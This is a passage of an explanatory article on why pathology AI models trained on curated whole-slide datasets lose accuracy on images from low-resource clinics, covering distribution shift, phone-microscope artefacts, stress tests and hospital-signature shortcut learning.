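# Pathology AI outside the benchmark: from curated slide datasets to images captured in low-resource clinics

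## Pathology images, diagnostic models and the measures used to test them

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. A pathologist diagnoses most cancers by examining a thin, stained slice of tissue under a microscope to decide whether it contains a tumour, what kind it is and how aggressive it looks. Since the early 2000s, automated scanners have been able to copy an entire glass slide into a digital file called a whole-slide image, and researchers have trained machine-learning models to analyse these images. In benchmark contests, some models have equalled or beaten pathologists at narrow tasks such as finding cancer that has spread to a lymph node, as Bani recounts in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026). Few have become regulated products. In *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) found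 only four authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, one of which analyses loose cells rather than tissue.

Most of these models are trained on clean slides digitised by expensive scanners in well-equipped hospitals. A clinic without such a scanner would have to use a phone, a microscope camera or a portable scanner. This produces a field-captured image, meaning one taken of a slide where care is given in a low-resource setting. Whether a model can interpret that image depends on every step between the patient and the prediction.

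### From patient to prediction

*The PAR dataset* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory routine at PAR Hospital in Erbil, Iraq. When a man there has suspected prostate cancer, a doctor uses a hollow needle to take thin cores of tissue from the prostate, by standard protocol six from each side. The laboratory fixes the cores in formalin to preserve their structure, removes the water with alcohol, clears the alcohol (often with xylene) and embeds the tissue in paraffin wax. A technician cuts the wax block into slices 3 to 4 thousandths of a millimetre thick, mounts them on glass and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink.

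All of this belongs to histology, the study of tissue sections. Cytology examines loose cells, which a clinician scrapes, brushes or suctions from the body. Staff smear the cells across a slide and stain them, without embedding them in wax or cutting sections. A smear is cheaper and quicker to make than a tissue section, but it carries less information because the cells have lost their arrangement. For example, pathologists grade prostate cancer by the pattern in which its glands grow, which a smear does not preserve. The cells in a smear also overlap and lie at different depths, so a single focus setting rarely captures them all.

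The scanner then photographs the slide in thousands of small tiles and stitches them into one image (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). Most clinical scanners work at 20× or 40× magnification, and a typical H&E slide at 20× takes up one to two gigabytes. At 40×, each pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres, and the whole image can contain about 10 billion pixels.

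Ordinary image models can't take in 10 billion pixels at once, so software cuts the image into patches, small squares that the model processes one by one. At 256 by 256 pixels, a common patch size, a slide that large yields about 150,000 patches, many of them bare glass. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the leading teams in a large competition sampled patches from each slide and ran them through a convolutional neural network, whose early layers respond to edges and colours and later layers to larger shapes. The teams then joined the outputs and trained a final set of layers to turn them into one grade for the slide.

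Such a model needs only one label per slide, so nobody has to outline the tumour by hand. According to Bani, this "weak supervision" made it possible to train on tens of thousands of slides. But the training data doesn't mark which part of the image the label is based on, so a model can use anything that predicts the label, including the medical-centre signature, which is the traces left by a laboratory's preparation, staining and scanning.

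Many recent systems start from a pathology foundation model, a large image model pretrained on many slides without task labels. Developers reuse the model's features for diagnostic tasks, where a much smaller classifier can turn them into a diagnosis. The features depend on which slides were used in pretraining. In one common pretraining method, the network receives differently cropped views of the same patch and learns to produce matching features for them. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 12,000 slides from a public American archive and 80,000 from the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

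### What the curated datasets contain

A curated dataset is a collection of images selected, cleaned and labelled for training or testing models. The public archive just mentioned is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which the commentary *HISTAI* describes as still the field's most widely used data resource. TCGA began as a genetics project, and its entry rules suited gene sequencing. According to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) Cancers Selected for Study*, samples had to come from primary, untreated tumours removed by surgery. They also had to be frozen and large enough, with tumour nuclei making up at least 80% of the sample (later 60%). A needle biopsy containing very little cancer would not have qualified. The archive draws on many laboratories; *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) traces the slides it analysed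 to 166 recorded source sites. But users clean it further. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence* started with 30,072 TCGA slides and excluded 952 for poor stain, blur and similar faults. Tumours appeared in 91% of the remaining 29,120. *Prediction and analysis of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes across 28 cancers by TILScout* excluded all frozen sections, along with any slides found by hand to have bubbles, overlapping tissue, poor staining or artificial markings.

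Camelyon is narrower and more carefully made. For *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) collected lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres and scanned them on three types of scanner. Most such nodes contain no cancer, so the team over-sampled the ones that do. In the first release, Camelyon16, 159 of 399 slides show metastases. An experienced technician checked every scan for focus. Where the H&E slide left doubt, the team examined a neighbouring slice with a second stain that highlights tumour cells. These are excellent practices for building a reference standard, but they make the slides tidier than a working laboratory's. In the review *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*, 26 of 73 studies used Camelyon16.

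The PANDA competition, which Bulten and colleagues organised in 2020, used 12,625 prostate biopsies from six sites, digitised with four scanner models. Developers received 10,616 of them, all from one Dutch and one Swedish institution, and 73% of those contained cancer. The Dutch labels came from routine pathology reports and the Swedish ones from a single specialist. Other public prostate collections also come mostly from Europe and North America. Muhammad Ali and colleagues list collections from Spain, Germany, Austria, Poland, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, with Singapore as the only location outside those regions. They widened this range by adding 339 slides from Iraqi patients in Erbil. Many of the hospital's original slides had faded in storage, so the laboratory cut fresh ones and a team in Stockholm scanned them, which means the images are cleaner than the hospital's archive.

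### Why low-resource clinics lack scanners and pathologists

The Pathologist's *Constant Demand Patchy Supply* uses data from 2019 to 2022 and counts about 108,000 pathologists in 162 countries, a mean of 14 per million people. The United States has 65 per million and Africa fewer than three. *Development of an online teaching platform* gives a lower African average of about one per million. Pathologists also cluster within countries. Ghana had 30, according to *Availability and geographic access to breast cancer pathology services in Ghana*, and seven of them worked in one Accra hospital. Training will not close the gap soon. In a talk summarised by the Royal College of Pathologists (2025), a speaker estimated that East, Central and Southern Africa would need over 400 years at current rates to match the ratios of rich countries.

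Equipment follows the same pattern. *Analysis of Anatomical pathology laboratory capabilities in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* found six laboratories in three of eleven provinces, which left more than 22 million people without cancer diagnosis. It found no slide scanners, or even microscopes with cameras. Buying a scanner is only part of the cost. *Trends in neuropathology training in Sub-Saharan Africa* also points to maintenance, unreliable power and slow internet, which matter when one slide fills a gigabyte. Muhammad Ali and colleagues describe a circle in which a region without scanners produces no data on whether AI works there, and so has less reason to invest in scanners.

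### The measures

A model gives each slide a score and classifies the case as positive if the score is above the operating threshold. Comparing these classifications with the reference diagnoses produces four counts. The table shows them for a representative PANDA algorithm on 741 American biopsies, calculated from the percentages that Bulten and colleagues published.

| | Cancer present | Benign | Total |
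|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls cancer | 480 | 63 | 543 |
| Model calls benign | 7 | 191 | 198 |
| Total | 487 | 254 | 741 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Counted here by biopsy, sensitivity is 480 of 487 (98.6%) and specificity is 191 of 254 (75.2%). Both are calculated from the columns of the table. A doctor interpreting a result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (480 of 543, or 88%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (191 of 198, or 96%).

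Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose the same algorithm, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reads 1,000 biopsies of which only 50 contain cancer. It finds 49 of the 50 cancers and raises about 236 false alarms, so a positive call is now correct about 17% of the time.

Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks cases no better than chance, and 1.0 means it ranks them perfectly. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can fail to show a serious fault. If a new camera raised every score by the same amount, healthy patients would begin to cross the threshold, but the AUC would not change.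 For the same reason, the AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

PANDA shows that specificity can fall at new sites while sensitivity barely changes. On held-back biopsies from the two development institutions, the representative algorithm had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 92.9%. Bulten and colleagues then ran an external validation, a test on patients and images from sites that supplied no development data. Sensitivity was 98.6% on the American set and 97.7% on a European one. Specificity fell to 75.2% and 84.3%, which means the algorithm called about one in four benign American biopsies cancerous, compared with about one in fourteen from the development institutions.

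The paper nonetheless reports successful generalisation, which is fair on its main measure, weighted kappa. This measure scores agreement on the cancer's grade and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It fell from 0.931 to 0.862 on the American set. On a subset that general pathologists also graded, the algorithms did about as well as the pathologists (0.828 against 0.820). The representative algorithm also had higher sensitivity there than the representative pathologist, 96.4% against 91.9%. But its specificity was 75.0%, against the pathologist's 95.0%, so it produced more false alarms, which the kappa alone does not show. All of these were whole-slide images from professional scanners in rich countries.

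### Three forms of distribution shift

Bulten and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to distribution shift, together with thresholds that the teams had set on European data alone. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it meets in use. Write x for an image and y for its correct label. Then P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image with that label, and shift means

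P_dev(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

where "dev" stands for development and "use" for the clinic. The joint probability splits in two ways, as P(y) × P(x | y) and as P(x) × P(y | x), and different parts of it can change.

The images can change while the disease stays the same. For example, the nuclei in the faded Erbil slides look paler after years in a cupboard, although the cancer is the same. This is a change in P(x | y), the distribution of images x given disease y. A different camera has the same kind of effect.

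The disease frequency, P(y), can also change. In Camelyon16, 40% of slides contain metastases because the organisers wanted many positive examples to learn from, whereas the great majority of sentinel nodes in routine care contain none. If a model's threshold suits the dataset, a larger share of its positive results will be false in the hospital, even if every image looks exactly like the training slides.

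The hardest change to notice is in P(y | x), the relation between image and label. Two Iraqi pathologists independently graded the Erbil slides from the same digital images. One called 164 slides benign and gave 41 the highest grade, while the other called 208 benign and gave 86 the highest grade. A model that had learned to grade like one pathologist would lose accuracy when scored against the other's grades, even on the same images.

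These three forms of change are separate in theory, but a move to the field usually brings all of them. If a model trained on TCGA were taken to eastern Congo, the images would change because someone would first have to supply a camera. The case mix would change as well. Nine in ten TCGA slides show tumours, whereas *Analysis of Anatomical pathology laboratory capabilities in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that inflammation and infection make up most of the local laboratories' cases. Only one centre in the region can run the antibody stains that settle doubtful cases, so the local reference diagnosis would often rest on H&E alone. The forms also overlap. If a poor lens blurs away the detail that separates a cancerous nucleus from an inflamed one, it changes both the image and what anyone can conclude from it.

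A clinic considering such a model needs to know how much accuracy the model loses on the clinic's own images and whether that loss harms patients. The harm also depends on whether a pathologist reviews the results. If one reviews every alarm, a false positive may take only a few minutes to check. Without a pathologist, it may send a healthy person for treatment, although the alternative to an imperfect model may be no diagnosis at all.

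## How images captured in low-resource settings differ from scanned slides

Field-captured images differ from whole-slide images because of how the tissue is prepared as well as how it is photographed. Tissue begins to decay while it waits for formalin, and old stains colour it weakly. A cheap lens then blurs the image, and the phone alters it further when saving it.

### Preparation

Once tissue leaves the body, its own enzymes digest it until formalin stops them. If a specimen waits for hours in a warm clinic, its nuclei shrink and smudge. In the image, each nucleus becomes a uniform blot and loses its chromatin texture, the fine light-and-dark pattern that pathologists use to tell cancerous nuclei from harmless ones. Delay also makes dividing cells harder to recognise, and their number helps determine the grade of some cancers.

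A section cut at 8 micrometres (µm) instead of 4 has about twice as much stained material for light to pass through, so it looks darker and nuclei at different depths overlap. Dark, crowded nuclei are also a sign of cancer, so a section cut too thick can look more suspicious than it should. A fold has the same effect in a band across the tissue, and that band is usually out of focus.

Pathologists generally ignore folds, air bubbles and blurred areas, but Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equipping Computational Pathology Systems with Artifact Processing Pipelines* that these may affect the output of models trained on clean tissue. Curated archives have faults too, though fewer. In *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, a quality-checking model rated 90% of TCGA slides usable, and ink seems to explain many of the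 unusable areas.

In a conventional cervical smear, which is spread directly onto the glass, blood and mucus can cover the cells. Overlapping cells also hide the outlines of the nuclei, which a model uses to measure their size and shape. The smear must be put in alcohol immediately. If it dries in the air first, the cells flatten and their nuclei spread out, looking larger and paler. An enlarged nucleus is one of the main signs of cervical precancer, so air-drying can make normal cells look precancerous. It also destroys the chromatin texture that might have revealed the error.

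Many laboratories now avoid some of this with liquid-based cytology, in which staff rinse the cells into a preservative and a machine lays them in a thin layer. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main commercial systems. ThinPrep draws the cells onto a filter, which flattens and breaks up clusters. SurePath spins them through a dense liquid, which leaves larger, three-dimensional clusters. The preservatives and the look of the nuclei also differ. Conventional smears remain common in low-resource settings because they need no such equipment.

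### Staining

Like H&E, the Papanicolaou (Pap) stain used for cervical smears relies on haematoxylin to colour the nuclei. In one common method, the technician overstains the slide and then removes the excess with acid alcohol. The nuclei end up too pale if the slide stays in the acid too long and too dark if it comes out too soon. Sultana and colleagues list other causes of colour change, including the age of the reagents, the room temperature and the pH of the water that turns haematoxylin blue. These changes can alter the contrast between a nucleus and its surroundings, so a pale stain can hide an abnormal nucleus and a heavy one can make a normal nucleus look abnormal.

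The Pap stain is harder to correct after imaging than H&E because it contains five dyes. A camera records only red, green and blue, so calculating the amount of each dye in a pixel means solving three equations with five unknowns. Different mixtures can therefore produce the same colour. H&E has only two dyes, which three channels can usually separate.

### Lens, light and focus

The finest detail a microscope can show depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the lens's numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. If the illumination matches the lens, the smallest distance at which two points remain distinct is

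d = 0.61 λ / NA

The smallest distance a microscope lens can resolve is d = 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of light and NA is the lens's numerical aperture. For green light (λ = 0.55 µm), d is about 0.45 µm for a scanner lens with an NA of 0.75 and 1.34 µm for a basic 10× lens with an NA of 0.25. A nucleus 8 µm wide therefore spans about 18 resolvable distances with the scanner lens and about six with the basic one. Six are enough to show the nucleus's approximate size and roundness, but not its chromatin texture.

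Pixel size limits image detail separately from lens quality. At 0.25 µm per pixel, an 8 µm nucleus is 32 pixels across. At 0.5 µm, it is 16 pixels across and covers a quarter as many pixels. Digital zoom can enlarge it back to 32 pixels, the size the model was trained on, but the software calculates the extra pixels from their neighbours, which adds no detail. Smaller pixels also can't restore detail blurred by a poor lens.

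Real phone microscopes resolve less detail than the formula predicts. Skandarajah, Reber and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Imaging with a Mobile Phone Microscope*, attached phones to a 3D-printed microscope and photographed a test pattern of ever-finer bars. The smallest spacing they could distinguish was 1.74 µm with a lens of NA 0.25 and 0.87 µm with one of NA 0.65. A higher-powered lens of NA 0.85 gave no measurable improvement, probably because of its cheap construction and the simple plastic diffuser that lit the slide. With the NA 0.25 lens, phones of five megapixels or more, including models from 2010, recorded nearly everything the lens could resolve, so the lens limited the resolution.

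A lens that resolves finer detail also has to be focused more precisely. *Towards ultra-low-cost smartphone microscopy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the depth of focus, the range of depths that look sharp at once, as proportional to λ/NA². If the constant is about one, this depth is roughly 9 µm at NA 0.25 and 1 µm at NA 0.75. The paper's phone microscope, which costs under $4 without the phone, has a focusing mechanism accurate to about 5 µm. That is precise enough for its low-power lens, which has a measured depth of focus of about 40 µm, but much too coarse for a lens that can show chromatin.

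Smears need more than one focus setting. A scanner can take a stack of images at different depths, but this makes the files 5 to 15 times larger. Sultana and colleagues reviewed 28 cervical datasets and found no reported use of such stacks. For 16 of the datasets, they found no information on how depth was handled.

Cheap optics also produce sharper images at the centre than at the edges. The phone microscope in *Cell-Phone-Based Platform for Biomedical Device Development and Education Applications* used a glass bead 1 mm wide as its lens. It resolved about 1.5 µm in the centre, but the edges were out of focus because the bead's focal surface is curved. Lighting can be uneven too. In *Low-Cost Mobile Phone Microscopy with a Reversed Mobile Phone Camera Lens*, a bare LED lit only 8.7% of the pixels to at least 66% of maximum brightness. Wax paper raised this to 34%, and adding a printed mask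 raised it to 81%. Without such fixes, a nucleus near the edge looks darker than an identical one in the middle, which a model may misinterpret as heavier staining.

### What the phone does to the picture

A phone is designed to take pleasing photographs, so it adjusts each picture automatically. White balance changes the strength of the red, green and blue channels to suit the scene. When Skandarajah and colleagues photographed one blood smear under an LED and a halogen lamp, the colours shifted because the iPhone 4 could not compensate for the change in lighting. Automatic exposure brightens or darkens a picture according to its average brightness, so the same nucleus can look different in a crowded field and a sparse one. Autofocus changed the apparent size of objects by as much as 6%, which matters when nuclear size is part of the diagnosis.

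Phones also sharpen edges. On two of the phones tested, the brightness overshot by more than 5% on either side of a sharp edge, which creates a halo. Around a nucleus, this halo could look like a thickened membrane. The pattern differed between the two phones, so one correction would not suit both. Phone microscopes also produce grainier images than benchtop ones, according to *Color calibration and fusion of lens-free and mobile-phone microscopy images*, and software that removes the grain can also remove fine chromatin texture.

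The phone then usually compresses the picture as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine variation. At the highest quality setting, a five-megapixel picture shrank from 15 megabytes to 1.7. Developers can't always avoid compression. *Development of Whole Slide Imaging on Smartphones* (Fu, 2018) tested 200 popular Android models and found only six that supplied uncompressed pictures at adequate resolution and full width. Some of the others cropped the uncompressed picture, losing up to a quarter of the field.

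Skandarajah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that phone microscopes can produce images suitable for diagnosis if users fix the light source and lock the focus, exposure and white balance. They considered the sharpening halos minor for most purposes. The phones they tested date from 2007 to 2012. Newer phones have better sensors but tend to process pictures more heavily, so the measurements are a better guide to the kinds of distortion than to how large those distortions are today.

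### Choosing what to photograph

A scanner copies the whole slide, while a person with a phone photographs parts of it. In tests by Skandarajah and colleagues, the circular field of view was 812 µm wide with the 10× lens and 205 µm wide with the 40× lens. Covering a square centimetre of tissue would take at least 190 photographs at 10×, or about 3,000 at 40×. Few clinics will take 3,000 photographs of one slide, so the operator has to choose which areas to photograph.

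If abnormal cells appear in 5% of the fields on a slide and someone photographs ten fields at random, the chance of missing every abnormal field is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and even a perfect model would then classify the slide as normal. A skilled operator would do better by finding suspicious areas first, but finding them is already part of the diagnosis. The model's measured accuracy then depends on help that a clinic without a trained microscopist doesn't have.

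Public datasets can hide how much experts helped by choosing the images. To build a collection of ThinPrep images, Welch, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BMT*, had a specialist pathologist choose one to five fields from each slide. Each field had to contain at least one diagnostic cell, and the pathologist avoided heavy overlap, debris, mucus and blood where possible. Two more pathologists then reviewed the images, and the team dropped any on which the three disagreed. This process makes the labels trustworthy, but it excludes much of what makes an ordinary smear hard to interpret.

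### Changing one thing at a time

Field images usually have several of these faults together, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it. Stress tests isolate the cause by adding one fault at a time to good images. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, ran one on a prostate-cancer model that was trained on TCGA slides and had scored above 98% in earlier external tests. They used six sets of 120,000 patches from four sources and kept only patches that the model had classified correctly, so every later error came from the added fault.

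They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of tumour patches found with the share of tumour calls that are correct. The score started at 1.00 in every set.

| Change made to each patch | F1 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random flip | above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | above 0.976 |
| Tissue stretched out of shape | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| JPEG quality lowered from 80% to as little as 15% | above 0.95 |
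| Synthetic thread across the tissue | as low as 0.92 |

Blur gave the most worrying result. At the two mildest levels, which pathologists still found tolerable, the model missed 0.7% and 4.95% of 50,000 tumour patches, and it did worse as the blur increased. A person may therefore accept a photograph as sharp enough when the model will fail on it. According to Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues, the main professional guidelines rely on checking focus by eye, since they set no objective threshold for it.

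With stronger blur, the misses clustered in patches containing a single gland or less, and in tumours that closely resemble normal tissue. Missing 5% of patches need not change the diagnosis when a large tumour fills hundreds of them, but a biopsy with one small focus of cancer has few other patches to make up for a miss. The false alarms often came from inflamed tissue, which is a concern in places such as eastern Congo, where such cases are common.

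Poor staining and changes in brightness and contrast also caused substantial losses. Raising brightness or contrast caused larger losses on one set of images than on the others. The team found that the scanner's operator had set both by eye for that set instead of using the manufacturer's calibration. A phone user who adjusts a picture until it looks right would be doing much the same thing.

Compression seems less harmful than blur. For *Impact of pre‐analytical variables on deep learning accuracy in histopathology*, Jones, Graff and colleagues photographed 30 slides, trained 924 models on either uncompressed images or JPEG copies, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues advise against JPEG quality below 80%, because their model began to lose accuracy at 75%. The two results are compatible, since a model trained on JPEGs has already learned from compressed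 images.

The stress test covered a single model and left out tissue folds, which are hard to simulate. It also didn't vary fixation time, section thickness or air-drying, so it didn't measure the effects of some of the faults most likely in a poorly equipped laboratory. It provides little evidence about what happens when an image is blurred, badly stained and unevenly lit at once.

### From SurePath to ThinPrep

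Welch and colleagues report that models with over 90% accuracy on images of cervical cells prepared with SurePath fell to as low as 60.29% on images of cells prepared with ThinPrep. The drop occurred even after domain adaptation, a technique that adjusts a model to unlabelled images from the new source. Sultana and colleagues cite this widely repeated result as evidence that preparation matters.

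In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Automated Cross-Preparation Diagnosis*, Karasu Benyes, Welch and colleagues (2022) trained eight models on a public SurePath collection to sort images into four grades, from normal to cancer. They then tested the models on ThinPrep images from a hospital in Rhode Island. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight.

| Model | SurePath, four grades | ThinPrep, two groups | ThinPrep, two groups, after adaptation |
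|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 94.51% | 88.24% | 92.65% |
| ResNet50 | 99.19% | 83.82% | 89.71% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 83.13% | 77.94% | 80.88% |
| Small network | 93.90% | 60.29% | 66.18% |
| Small network with compressed input | 96.54% | 58.82% | 60.29% |

The well-known figure is the worst result after adaptation, and the best model reached 92.65%. EfficientNetB0 scored 83.13% on SurePath, so the claim that every model exceeded 90% there is also wrong.

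The table's columns also measure different tasks. For the ThinPrep scores, the models only had to separate normal and low-grade images from high-grade and cancerous ones, which is easier than assigning one of four grades. On the original four-grade task, which gives a fairer comparison, ResNet101 fell 33 percentage points before adaptation, from 94.51% to 61.76%.

The test was small. Karasu Benyes and colleagues report 230 ThinPrep images, but their percentages fit 68, the number they first collected. On that count, the weakest model's accuracy of 60.29% means it got 41 of 68 right. The published error rates imply that 38 of the 68 were high-grade or cancerous, so a model that always gave that answer would have got 38 right. The weakest model got only three more, so almost nothing it had learned carried over to these images.

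The starting scores are also uncertain. When the team trained ResNet101 five times on the same SurePath data, its accuracy ranged from 41.67% to 96.75%. They also rotated and flipped copies of images before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so versions of one image could have ended up in both, which would inflate the SurePath scores. The two collections differed in staining and magnification as well as preparation, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from preparation. It is still good evidence that accuracy can collapse between two professional preparations, but it didn't test conventional smears, which differ from both.

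### What software can and cannot undo

Software can reverse a change only if the altered image still contains enough information to work out the original. Phones, for instance, store brightness values that are not proportional to the light received, but Skandarajah and colleagues restored proportionality almost perfectly by raising each value to the power 2.2. A white-balance shift mostly multiplies each colour channel by a number, so software can divide by that number if it is known. A change of scale is also easy to correct if the captured image is sharp enough.

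The same kind of adjustment destroys information when it pushes a pixel to its maximum value. Skandarajah and colleagues placed a red film over bright pinholes, where the true ratio of red to green light was 10 to 1. The phone raised its exposure until both channels reached their maximum, so the recorded ratio became 1 to 1. This is the same ratio it would record for white light, and no later correction can recover the original one.

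Other changes are partly reversible. Software can brighten the dark corner of an unevenly lit picture, but it brightens the noise there too. It can also boost fine detail that a lens has weakened, but it can't recover detail too fine for the lens to resolve, because that detail never reached the camera. An enhancement program may add realistic chromatin in its place, but this is based on patterns from other slides and may not match the patient's actual nuclei.

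Stain normalisation, which matches an image's colours to a reference, can correct a colour shift, but it can't recover contrast from a nucleus that took up almost no dye. To see how different faults mislead a model, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues mapped which parts of an image patch most influenced the model's answer. With blur, roughly the same parts mattered even after the answer became wrong, which suggests that the detail in them was lost. With a different stain, the tissue was still visible, but different parts influenced the answer, so the model was responding to other features.

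Threads and dark spots seemed mainly to hide the tissue beneath them, but their appearance may also affect models. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, training with real artefacts pasted onto tissue made models more robust to severe artefacts, whereas training with areas of the same shape erased did not.

To recover information missing from an image, someone has to repeat the step where it was lost. An operator can photograph a missed field or refocus a blurred one while the slide is still on the microscope. A technician can cut and stain a new section if the laboratory has kept the wax block. But if the tissue decayed before it reached formalin, every section from that block will have the same fault, and the patient may need another biopsy.

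## How models learn the laboratory along with the disease

A model can fail at a new hospital even when the slides there are sharp and well stained. If its training slides came from several laboratories, it may have learned to recognise the visual traces of each laboratory, known as a medical-centre signature, and to predict the diagnosis from them. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to the disease.

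### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 slides from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a cancer centre, and 900 of its slides show cancer. Hospital B mostly examines healthy people, and only 100 of its slides show cancer. Hospital A's stain is slightly more purple. A model that ignored the cells and called the more purple slides cancerous would be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 slides, or 90%.

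Training pushes a model towards this rule. At each step, software compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Any feature that reduces the error gains weight, even if it has nothing to do with cancer. Colour is easy to pick up because it appears in every patch, whereas a tumour may occupy only a few. The model will probably also learn something about the cells, since colour gives the wrong answer on 200 slides, but doing so reduces the error less than it would if colour were no help.

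The usual test, on a randomly chosen fifth of the slides, doesn't expose the problem because those slides come from the same two hospitals in about the same proportions. The colour rule again scores about 90% for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Only separate results for each hospital would reveal that the rule calls every benign slide at Hospital A cancerous and misses every cancer at Hospital B. At a third hospital, its answers would depend on which hospital's stain the slides resembled.

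### Hospital signatures in TCGA

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that TCGA meets both conditions for a shortcut, because its patients and its slides both differ between hospitals. The study covered more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, and in all six the stage of disease varied by hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide had an average AUC that ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead averaged only 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the first network's performance.

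Colour correction did not remove the signature. The AUC for naming the hospital stayed above 0.85 on average with every method the team tried, partly because the slides also differed in texture. In a separate experiment, the team added an artificial staining fault to some of the slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still at least 0.934 after colour correction.

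To find out how much models gain from these signatures, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features in two ways. For the standard test, they divided the patients into three groups without regard to hospital, trained on two groups and tested on the third. For the stricter test, they kept all of a hospital's patients in one group, so the network was never tested on slides from a hospital it had trained on. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average in the stricter test. Of the 56 features the networks could predict in the standard test, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable.

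| Feature | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy fell much less for features that pathologists can see in the tissue. The networks predicted tumour grade and the main types of breast cancer almost as well when the training and test slides came from different hospitals. This is reassuring for ordinary diagnosis, and it suggests that shortcuts matter most when the tissue shows little evidence of the feature being predicted.

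However, a network may do worse at an unfamiliar hospital simply because the images look different, and results for rare mutations depend on few patients. A lower AUC therefore does not prove that the network learned a shortcut. The ancestry results are more specific evidence of one. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. After standard training, networks more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as African than they did when training and testing used different hospitals. This would be expected if the networks had linked Chicago's slides with African ancestry.

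A network doesn't need training on hospital names to pick up these signatures. *Biased data, biased AI* tested whether features from two existing networks could identify which of more than 140 institutions each of 8,579 TCGA slides came from. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the right institution 70% of the time, and those from a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so over 86% of the time.

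### The robustness index

Pathology foundation models learn to recognise a laboratory's stain and scanner, although pretraining includes no diagnoses that these could help predict. Two crops of one patch share a stain and scanner, so a network trained to match crops can do so more easily by recognising these features. Developers can discourage this by varying the colours at random, but models usually still learn to recognise the laboratory.

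A foundation model converts each patch into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Patches with similar vectors are called neighbours. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (January 2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen used neighbours to define a robustness index, which measures how far a model's features reflect biology rather than the medical centre. They took 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five centres and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. The index was the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest score they discuss is 0.74, for Phikon-v2.

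The team also examined the errors of a simple classifier that gave each patch the most common label among its neighbours. When it confused breast and colon cancer, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, one in five would have come from the same centre as the patch, but with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, expanded this into a public benchmark called PathoROB, and *Nature Communications* published the final study in June 2026. It covers 20 foundation models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, with about 100,000 patches in four datasets:

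- The Camelyon set contains tumour and normal lymph-node tissue. The index compares patches from two Dutch hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht.
- TCGA 4×4 combines four cancer types with four centres.
- TCGA 2×2 contains 94 smaller comparisons, each between two cancer types at two centres.
- Tolkach-ESCA contains six classes of oesophageal tissue, and the index compares three groups of patients.

The sets used for the index contain equal numbers of patches for each combination of class and centre, so knowing a patch's centre does not help predict its class.

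PathoROB also changed the formula. A neighbour with the same class and the same centre as the patch could be close for either reason, so the new index ignores it. It also ignores neighbours that share neither. For each patch i, it counts only two kinds of neighbour:

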